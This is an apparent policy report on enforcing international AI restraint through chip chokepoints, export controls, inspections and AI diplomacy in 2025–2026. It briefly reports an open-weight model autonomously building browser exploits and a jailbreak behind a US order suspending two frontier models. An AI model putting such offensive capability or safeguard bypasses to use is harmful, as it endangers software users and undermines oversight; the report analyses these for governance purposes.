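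A cut-off aimed at a single country would also leave its existing chips in place. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. That would be around 3.3 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, dozens of times what the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the example above would need.

Controls on chipmaking equipment stay useful for longer than controls on chips, because chips become outdated within a few years while a factory can keep producing them for many. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has a draft treaty that presumes approval for sales of chips between members, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. If equipment sales were treated the same way as chip sales, a country could join, build its own supply chain with the other members' help, and then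 leave.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Members of an agreement will want proof that the others are complying. Chokepoint states and home states are each well placed to provide a different part of this proof.

A chokepoint state can count new chips where companies make them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes starting with memory production and processor fabrication, then following the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly. There are few sites to monitor, since most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which perhaps two or three plants can run. AI chips are easy to tell apart from phone chips made on the same lines, because they have far more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices.

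Auditors can check counts from different steps against one another. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of memory. If auditors of the memory makers count 8 million stacks shipped to packaging plants, and auditors at TSMC count 2 million dies, the plants can finish at most 1 million chips. If they ship 950,000 and can show auditors 20,000 rejects, someone has to explain the missing 30,000. To hide production, a company would have to falsify records in at least two countries.

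After the chips leave the factory, enforcement falls to whoever can enter the data centres. Belfield proposes a registry of chips, followed by chain-of-custody rules and random audits. Random audits are efficient when the registry is complete. If a company has secretly moved 1 percent of its registered chips, an auditor who checks for 300 registered chips at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

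Finding a chip in its rack doesn't show what it is doing, so Belfield would also have data centres send auditors detailed but anonymised usage reports. He describes one proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to chips at random. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects trade secrets but means that someone still has to investigate what it is being used for. Scher and colleagues think inspectors will need continuing physical access at first, because the technology for remote checks is immature.

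Most of these inspections would take place at cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* finds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, mainly from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute. The US government could therefore open most of that compute to inspection by dealing with only five companies, and no chokepoint state can offer anything similar.

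Chips sold before the counting began are hard to account for, because factory audits will miss them and random checks can't find a chip that was never on the register. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. The arithmetic supports this, since one percent of the mid-2026 stock is 330,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about four days under the same assumptions as before.

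They don't trust voluntary declarations either, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They would instead search for old chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections. Chokepoint states can help with sales records, because their companies know how many chips they made and for which customers. Home states would have to do most of the rest.

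*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests banning the production of AI chips altogether if members could not monitor it or prevent smuggling. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that factories were not making AI chips, and there would be no new chips to divert. But the world would lose the benefits of those chips in ordinary uses, and the chokepoint states would lose one of their most valuable industries.

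### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given capability level by a factor of three each year. Some advances come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving by itself, according to the same research.

Installed chips therefore become more useful every year, which limits what denying new chips can achieve. Hardware grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and algorithms improve threefold, so the world's effective computing power grows by a factor of 7.8. A complete halt in chip production would cut that to a factor of three. Progress in algorithms might also slow, since researchers need chips for their experiments, but it would not stop.

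Compute thresholds have the same weakness. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 chips would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's limit for a training run. After one year of progress at the estimated rate, they could match the result of such a run in eight months, and after three years, in less than one month. Members would have to keep lowering the limits until these covered ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as impractical and wrong.

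They propose restricting the research itself. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblower schemes and intelligence. They acknowledge that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. Enforcement would fall to the states where the researchers live and work. Supplying lithography machines doesn't give a state control over ideas, so faster progress in algorithms makes home states more important to an agreement and chokepoint states less important.

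### Public weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can start from that model instead of training an equivalent from scratch. This shortens the lag in the restraint model. Outsiders also need far fewer chips to run or adapt the published model than its developer needed to build it.

A recent experiment shows how little hardware and money some dangerous uses require. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with public weights. The model worked offline and without human help. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Each attack cost about $1,000. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, so the test does not prove that the model can break into anything. But neither a chip embargo nor a limit on large training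 runs would stop someone with $1,000 and a copy of the weights.

Home states have a chance to act before a model's weights are published. Stanford HAI finds that unrestricted public weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025, after access through an online service, so an agreement that ignored publication would leave out a large part of the field. Scher and colleagues conclude that once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control the use of chips as well as training, which requires much more intrusive inspection. They would rather stop before such a model exists.

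### Chips in third countries

Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China. The remaining 18 percent, or roughly 6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, is in other countries.

Restraint is harder to enforce because a chip's owner, location and user can each fall under a different government. Epoch AI notes that large American companies commonly build data centres abroad, and that Chinese companies can rent computing power outside China. The US government can give orders to an American owner wherever its chips are. The Chinese government can give orders to a Chinese developer but not to the foreign company it rents from, and may not know about the rental. A developer from a non-member state could rent chips in another non-member state and escape both governments' control.

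Smuggling through third countries weakens denial. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Factory counts would make diversion easier to notice, because a registered chip that left TSMC for Malaysia should still be there when an auditor checks, though the auditor would need Malaysia's consent to inspect it.

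The host country's cooperation therefore matters to both kinds of agreement, even if it has no frontier developer and no chip chokepoint. A supplier can seek it by making access for inspectors a condition of sale. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies this idea to whole states. Under its draft treaty, members could buy chips only for monitored sites, and non-members could not buy them at all. Non-members could still rent chips in a member's data centres under the same monitoring, though members could ban that too if it proved too risky.

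## Who decides whether a chokepoint is used

The Dutch government can stop ASML from shipping a lithography machine to China, but the US government can usually do so too, even without Dutch agreement. The US has similar power over TSMC's chips, Korean memory and much Japanese equipment, so an agreement to withhold these products from China might not need the chokepoint states' consent. The record since 2022 suggests that these states have little control over whether a restriction happens, but a fair amount over when it starts and how much it covers.

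### National export licences

All four governments require licences for exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

Dutch companies apply to the Dutch government for export licences, which the European Commission can't grant or refuse. A 2021 EU regulation sets a common list of controlled goods. Most of the list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions. But the regulation also lets a member state add goods by itself on grounds of public security, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for its most advanced immersion DUV machines. Other EU states may apply the Dutch list to exports from their own territory.

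Japan's trade ministry issues licences under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act and can add products by ministerial order. South Korea's trade ministry licenses "strategic items", and a second law makes companies seek approval or notify the government before they transfer certain core technologies abroad, including advanced memory processes. Taiwan licenses "strategic high-tech commodities" and keeps a list of foreign companies that Taiwanese firms can't supply without permission. It added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025.

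Governments have used these powers for their own purposes. Japan's 2019 restrictions on chipmaking chemicals arose from a dispute with South Korea. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office. Taiwan suspended the limits within days to allow talks.

### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. The "de minimis" rule extends them to foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts.

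Suppose ASML builds an older type of immersion machine in the Netherlands for a Chinese factory that makes 7-nanometre chips. The machine costs $60 million and contains $6 million of controlled American parts, including a light source from ASML's California subsidiary, Cymer. (The prices are invented.) US officials would go through four steps:

1. They add up the American parts, which make up 10 percent of the machine's value. The usual threshold for China is 25 percent, so the ordinary rule would not apply. In October 2023, however, the United States cut the threshold to zero for this type of machine when it is going to an advanced chip factory. A single American part is now enough.
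2. If ASML had replaced every American part, they would ask how the machine was made. The FDPR can apply if the machine is the direct product of American software or technology, or if it contains a chip made on American equipment. Most chips are, so the machine's own electronics could bring it under the rule.
3. They check the destination. The same machine would not need this licence if the buyer were a factory in Germany.
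4. They look for an exemption. The version of the FDPR from December 2024 exempts equipment shipped from countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. The October 2023 rule also gives way once the exporting country adopts a matching control. ASML would then need only a Dutch licence, but it might need an American one as well if it shipped the machine from a warehouse in Singapore.

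ASML could ignore an American refusal, but the penalties would be severe. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology. ASML would struggle without that technology. According to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, it makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and their light source comes from San Diego.

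### The negotiations of 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and pressed its allies to adopt equivalent rules. It wanted the Netherlands to limit sales of ASML's advanced immersion machines and Japan to limit sales of tools from companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon. The Dutch had kept EUV machines from China since 2019.

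The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that November that Washington could not simply impose such changes, because "the Americans need us too." President Biden raised the matter with Prime Minister Rutte at the White House in January 2023, and by the end of the month the two governments had an unpublished deal. Japan reached an understanding with Washington around the same time.

Japan put its part into effect first. In March 2023 it announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment. The requirements took effect in July and did not name China. The Dutch rules, published in June, took effect in September and covered ASML's three most advanced immersion models.

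The Dutch government then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, which draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, cites reports that ASML sent China 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and 16 in November. If all 37 were immersion machines, China received about a fifth of its 2021 to 2024 imports of immersion machines in those two months.

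The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, raised this with ASML's chief executive in November, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him too. The size of the sales had surprised the Dutch government. In January 2024 it revoked licences for two of the three models.

The United States also wanted to stop sales of older immersion machines, which the Dutch rules did not cover. It used the zero threshold to claim authority over them in October 2023. The Netherlands adopted a matching licence requirement in September 2024, which ended the American claim and returned the decision to the Dutch government.

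The allies conceded less on servicing. American officials pressed both governments during 2024 to stop their companies from maintaining advanced tools in China. Neither agreed to a general ban, and Chinese officials reportedly warned Tokyo of retaliation if it went further.

ASML's sales to China rose during the negotiations. China accounted for 26 percent of its immersion DUV sales in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. China also provided nearly half of Tokyo Electron's revenue in early 2024. Chinese factories were buying what they still could, partly because they expected tighter rules. The share has since fallen. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its total sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026).

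### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a US bill to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools in China, would replace this bargaining with a deadline. Its supporters object that allied companies can still do business that American companies can't. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) notes that the Dutch immersion machines China has imported contain American technology.

Under Representative Michael Baumgartner's April version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), US officials would list "key chokepoint" equipment and negotiate with every friendly country that produces it. If a country had not adopted matching controls by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that country's exports. It could claim authority over the equipment directly, restrict the use of American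 components in it, or remove exemptions for allies. The US government could lift these controls if the country later complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its own. The act would expire after five years.

Congress would in effect be making its own list of chokepoint states, since a country qualifies by what it makes. But a country on that list could not prevent the restriction by refusing. It could only choose whether its own officials or American ones handled the licences.

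Baumgartner's version gave allies 240 days, with one possible extension of 60. The version now before Congress would give them 150 days, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill was not yet law on 5 December.

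The Dutch government has opposed the US bill throughout, even though it joined the US-led Pax Silica in June. In November its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the United States should not determine Dutch companies' export policies. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026), his government was coordinating with Berlin, Paris and the European Commission. If Congress passed the bill, the Dutch government would ask the US government to hold off on applying it, which is a weak position for a government that has a monopoly to bargain with.

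IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Negotiators in Congress gave the company some relief by replacing an outright servicing ban with a requirement for US permission. Dutch lobbying may have helped, but Baumgartner's text had already taken the same approach in April.

Enforcement could still be weaker than the text requires. ChinaTalk expects the administration to do the minimum. It also points out that most of the engineers who maintain ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China are Chinese. If the companies had to withdraw, Chinese factories could hire those engineers directly.

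### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs. A state can use a hub to gather information or deny rivals access to the network, but only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can exercise that authority. Having the central firm's headquarters in its territory isn't enough.

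One example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under EU rules, after heavy pressure from the United States. Belgium, the host state, was not the main force behind the disconnection.

The table applies the same test to the four chokepoint states. The last column shows how the United States has used, or could use, its authority over the same firms.

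| State | Central firm | Use of its own authority | US authority over the same firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML | Licences for immersion machines, 2023 and 2024 | Zero threshold for older immersion machines, 2023 |
| Taiwan | TSMC | Limits on chip exports to South Africa, announced and suspended in 2025 | FDPR ended TSMC's sales to Huawei, 2020 |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung | Approval or notification for transfers of core memory technology | FDPR restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, 2024 |
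| Japan | Many firms, none as central as ASML | Chemicals, 2019; 23 types of equipment, 2023 | Exempt from the 2024 equipment rule, but the MATCH Act could end that |

The Netherlands and Taiwan clearly meet both conditions. South Korea meets them only if its two memory makers count as one hub. Japan has the legal authority, but its central position is spread across many companies. Its materials may give it more independence than its machines do, because photoresist contains no American chips.

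The United States also meets the second condition for most of these firms, even though they are based elsewhere. The clearest example is TSMC, which stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of an American rule. Huawei had provided about 14 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2019. Taiwan's government did not add Huawei to its own export control list until almost five years after TSMC stopped supplying it.

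Two governments with authority over one firm each have a veto, so a sale happens only if both allow it. What this means for an agreement depends on what its members want to do:

- If they want to keep machines from China, Washington can often refuse on the Netherlands' behalf. Dutch consent then mainly buys better enforcement, since Dutch officials can inspect ASML's records and prosecute violations at home.
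- If they want to offer China machines in return for restraint, a Dutch promise is worth little unless the United States also agrees to the sale.
- If they want to restrain the United States itself, American law is no help to them, and everything depends on whether chokepoint states would use their own.

### How much room did the allies have?

The allies arguably had real bargaining power. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, at a cost to companies such as Lam Research, and a senior Commerce Department official called this a "down payment" to win allied support. The Dutch government then took almost a year to put its rules into effect and let ASML ship dozens of machines in the meantime. American officials could have used the FDPR from the start but chose not to, mostly because the Biden administration wanted allies to cooperate voluntarily. Even the zero threshold helped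 the Dutch, because they could tell Beijing that the Americans had forced them.

Allies have defeated American claims of this kind before. In 1982, according to ChinaTalk, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months.

The opposing case is that the allies mostly did what Washington wanted. *Challenges to Chokepoints* quotes one former US official as saying that the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to", and the interviews as a whole support the view that it would not have acted so soon without US pressure. Part of the apparent delay came from a schedule that both sides had agreed in advance. The extra shipments ended soon after Washington learned of them. Another official described the foreign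 direct product rule (FDPR) as a "pistol on the table", and none of the former US officials gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for not using it.

Security ties make refusal even harder. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are US treaty allies, and Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States. The blogger guywj argues in *The Future’s Not Set* that ASML gave the Dutch almost no leverage because Washington could escalate in security, finance and trade.

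The second account explains the outcome better, since Dutch policy moved toward the American position at every stage. But the first explains the timing, which matters for an agreement on AI because immersion machines delivered in late 2023 can make 7-nanometre chips for years. In the interviews, former officials who held the stronger position may have underestimated how much the other side's objections affected them.

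The 1982 precedent is also less encouraging than it looks. Europe badly wanted Soviet gas, whereas the present dispute threatens the income of particular companies. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply, but many large ones left Iran anyway to protect their American business, and ASML would face the same choice.

Much of the allies' freedom to decide came from the Biden administration's decision to hold back, so a different president or Congress could take it away. The MATCH Act would remove most of it.

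### Using a chokepoint against Washington

A chokepoint state might also want to influence the United States, for instance by withholding equipment until Washington accepted limits on American developers. *Challenges to Chokepoints* sets three conditions for this. The leading power must be unable to replace the input easily, it must lose more from a cut-off than the chokepoint state does, and the chokepoint state must be able to withstand retaliation for long enough.

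ASML meets the first condition, but the other two are much harder to meet. To hurt American AI companies, the Netherlands would have to stop sales to TSMC and Intel, which would cost ASML most of its EUV business. The damage would spread through the Dutch economy, because ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

The United States could also retaliate faster than the Netherlands could do harm. Existing chip factories would keep running for some time without new EUV machines, but ASML would soon run short of American parts. Washington's other options, according to Brookings, include licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms for cloud services, tariffs on semiconductors and pressure through security ties. Japan's Noetra project, which is building AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors.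 South Korea's national model programme also depends on Nvidia.

These obstacles are smaller for a group than for one country, so guywj wants middle powers to pool their chokepoints in a coalition. Brookings would rather not treat chokepoints as a means of pressure at all, because that would invite a confrontation. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to hold back.

### The Fable shutdown

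Access to American models is a newer form of leverage. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Brookings, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

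The government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The demonstration Anthropic saw found a few minor, known software flaws, and Anthropic argued that other public models could find them too. This account comes from a company that wanted the order withdrawn, but the government published no fuller one at the time.

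The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious activity, to look for and fix security weaknesses, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The episode shows that a home state can cut off foreign users' access to a frontier model within hours. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls it the most significant step the US had taken to restrict access to the most advanced models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order for voluntary government vetting of such models before release. Export law gave officials the power to compel companies, which the vetting scheme did not.

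The order is much weaker evidence that the United States withholds models to pressure other countries. Washington asked no foreign government for anything, and the terms for ending the order all concerned Anthropic's conduct. An order meant to pressure the Netherlands, for example, would more likely have blocked Dutch customers and left American ones connected. Still, such an order would rest on the same legal power, and a government that depends on American models has to consider that before it holds back a shipment of lithography machines.

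## How existing AI groupings chose their members

Governments have formed several AI groupings since 2023, none of which creates legally binding obligations. The table compares the membership of six of these groupings with the four chokepoint states and the longer list of developer states, which includes the United Kingdom and France. It counts the United States only as a developer state, although American firms also control chip chokepoints.

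| Grouping | Members | Developer states, of 4 | Chokepoint states, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, August 2026 | 25 states | At least 2: United States, United Kingdom | 3: Netherlands, Japan, South Korea |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 states | 2: United States, United Kingdom | 2: Japan, South Korea |
| US–China talks, 2026 | 2 states | 2: United States, China | None |
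| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 states and the EU | All 4 | 3: Netherlands, Japan, South Korea |
| Network of AI safety institutes, at its launch in 2024 | 9 states and the EU | 3: United States, United Kingdom, France | 2: Japan, South Korea |
| Paris Call, list of 10 November 2026 | 9 states | 2: United Kingdom, France | 2: Netherlands, Japan |

Taiwan has signed none of these agreements. The Bletchley Declaration is the only one that includes both China and a chokepoint state, and its commitments are the least demanding.

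### Pax Silica

Pax Silica comes closest to the chokepoint criterion. The United States launched it in December 2025 with six other signatories: the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The initiative aims to make supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure more secure, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington technology think tank ITIF. Members gain access to shared investments in AI projects. The framework also encourages them to coordinate export controls (Stanciuc 2026, *Pax Silica*), but it does not oblige anyone to refuse a sale.

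Even the founding list fitted the criterion only loosely. Japan and South Korea qualified, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, which have the strongest chokepoints, were not among the founding signatories. The Netherlands joined in June 2026. Taiwan takes part without signing, probably because of China's claim to the island.

By August the declaration had 25 signatories, and the Netherlands was the only newcomer from the chokepoint list. Four of the seven founders, or 57 percent, were on one of the two lists. Of the eight states on the lists, China and Taiwan have not signed, so at most six of the 25 signatories, or 24 percent, are on either list.

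One explanation for this growth is that Pax Silica admits countries that are useful, even if others could replace them. Kazakhstan, which joined in June, has large reserves of minerals needed for advanced chips. Qatar can offer gas, helium and money, but the helium shortage earlier in 2026 suggested that chipmakers could cope for a while without Qatari helium.

Some of Pax Silica's other members make more sense if the group's purpose is to stop chips from being diverted to China. Singapore makes no irreplaceable chip input, but companies can ship or resell chips through its trading hub. Part of Pax Silica's growth therefore suggests that the chokepoint criterion is incomplete, because it leaves out states that can stop resales.

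The declaration is also non-binding, so a country that signs it gives up very little and gains a better relationship with Washington. An even looser text, the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, had 35 signatories by August. Stanciuc reports that signing it means agreeing symbolically on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States.

Pax Silica is poor evidence about whether a group of chokepoint states could hold together, because it has never asked its members to withhold anything. Nobody knows which of the 25 would comply. If members had to refuse sales, most of the newcomers would have nothing to withhold, and each one that chips could pass through would need policing.

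### The draft letter and China's rival framework

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both China's AI framework and Pax Silica. That alarmed Washington, according to a Reuters report that Stanciuc summarises. Reuters had seen a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In it, the department warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and described signing Pax Silica as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". The department did not name China in the draft, which was undated. Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change first.

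The Chinese framework is probably the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. Unlike a minilateral agreement, it is open to any country, and it appeals especially to developing countries that have neither frontier developers nor chip industries. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Many governments would get more immediate use from a model they can download and run than from a place in a supply chain.

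The United States has a reasonable case for asking members to choose between it and China. China has used its control of minerals to retaliate in trade disputes, so a mineral supplier with commitments to both countries might fail to supply the United States when it needed the minerals most. But the draft demands loyalty from all members, including some that made only a symbolic commitment. The declaration itself also gave the United States little to threaten them with, because it has no penalties and no procedure for expelling a member.

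The rule would also hurt AI safety. If joining Pax Silica meant avoiding all Chinese AI initiatives, its members could not help bring China into a wider agreement, and Washington would have to do that work alone.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). They agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). One purpose is to prevent unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology.

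This is closer to denial than anything in the original Pax Silica, yet the Netherlands and Taiwan, which hold the two strongest chokepoints, are missing. Without them, the group has no control over ASML's lithography machines or TSMC's factories in Taiwan except through American law. The Netherlands was protesting the MATCH Act in the same month, which may explain its absence, but not signing on the first day doesn't mean it refused. It took six months to join Pax Silica.

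Press reports had mentioned no further signatories by early December. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (25 November 2026) and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (3 December 2026) both still listed the United States and nine others.

The drop from 25 signatories to ten might mean that countries are more cautious about controls than about investment. But the declaration is mild. It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project in Panama to verify cargo, and questions how the governments will pay for these commitments and monitor them. The Panama project is more relevant to denial than the fund is,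 because smugglers depend on false descriptions of their cargo.

The day after the declaration, which Singapore signed, the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore and four other countries. The US government evidently did not regard Singapore's promise as a substitute for its own controls. Other countries could conclude that joining does not improve access to chips, which would weaken one of the main reasons to join.

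Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising the AI supply chain. The ten governments thus faced some of the diplomatic backlash that denying China supplies would bring, although they had not yet agreed to deny anything.

### The US–China talks

The United States and China are the nearest case of the developer criterion, but their talks on AI grew out of wider diplomacy. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, mainly to discuss trade and security, and AI was one subject among many. Nobody selected the two countries for an AI agreement, although an agreement on restraint needs them more than any others.

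The May summit in Beijing produced no signed commitment on AI. American and Chinese officials then held an AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Roytburg calls this dialogue their first, although officials from the two countries had met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

Accounts of the September summit in Washington differ on how much the two leaders achieved. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, saw "no specific new AI developments". On regulating advanced AI, Trump intended to "leave it exactly where it is", and he named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. According to Mills, the two sides had agreed only to continue the dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents.

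Later on 26 September, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. This is a fair argument for the channel, since if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, officials would need a quick way to explain that the attack was an accident. But the channel would deal with accidents only after they happen, and it places no requirements on the developers whose models might cause them.

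The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. An agreement on restraint would need a specific definition, since inspectors can't enforce a limit on something undefined.

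The clearest commitment from Shenzhen concerns military AI, and even that has two versions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne. He then described a rule against launching a "major military operation" without human involvement. The second version is much narrower because it would let a drone choose and attack a single target by itself if neither side considered the attack a major operation. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

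In November 2024 Biden and Xi made a similarly general promise, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military action, but neither promise includes inspections or penalties.

The American government signed the San Francisco Declaration on the 15th, tightened its chip controls on the 16th and agreed to the guardrails on the 19th. Only the chip controls have legal force, and companies can be prosecuted for breaking them. Nobody has published a list of what the guardrails would require companies to do.

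Bessent's comments to CNBC give reason to doubt that this will change soon. He said American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who holds that view will see a pause as a loss of protection. The next chance for progress is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Ng expects the two leaders to meet again.

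These talks suggest that an agreement needs more than the right members. The two governments have met repeatedly without a large group to slow them down, but neither has offered to restrain its developers.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited a wide range of countries, including China. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the summit's declaration. The signatories included seven of the eight states on the two lists, all except Taiwan.

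The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to identify shared risks, build the scientific evidence, develop their own policies and keep meeting. They did not agree to limit training, restrict chips or let anyone inspect developers. The declaration's most lasting product is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a scientific review that the summit's participants supported.

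On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU backed a plan for governments to test new models with leading AI companies before release. The group did not include China or the Netherlands. Britain had persuaded China to sign a general statement about risk, but the first practical arrangement went ahead without China.

The wider group soon split. Two major summits later, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement while the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The new American government objected to what it saw as excessive regulation, so a change of leadership in one essential state was enough to undo the consensus. Heavier obligations alone don't explain the split, because the Paris statement was not binding either.

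### The network of AI safety institutes

The network of AI safety institutes chooses members by whether their governments have a body that can test advanced AI, rather than by whether they have frontier developers or chip chokepoints. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the American institute had already done.

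The Netherlands takes part only through the EU. China and Taiwan have no seats, although Chinese research organisations formed a counterpart to the institutes in early 2025 and Taiwan opened an AI evaluation centre in late 2023.

The network mainly works to make tests comparable. In its first joint exercise, institutes from several countries tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights, for academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages. They found that small differences in how each team ran a test could change the result. Under a treaty, two governments that tested the same model in slightly different ways might reach opposite conclusions about whether its developer had broken the rules.

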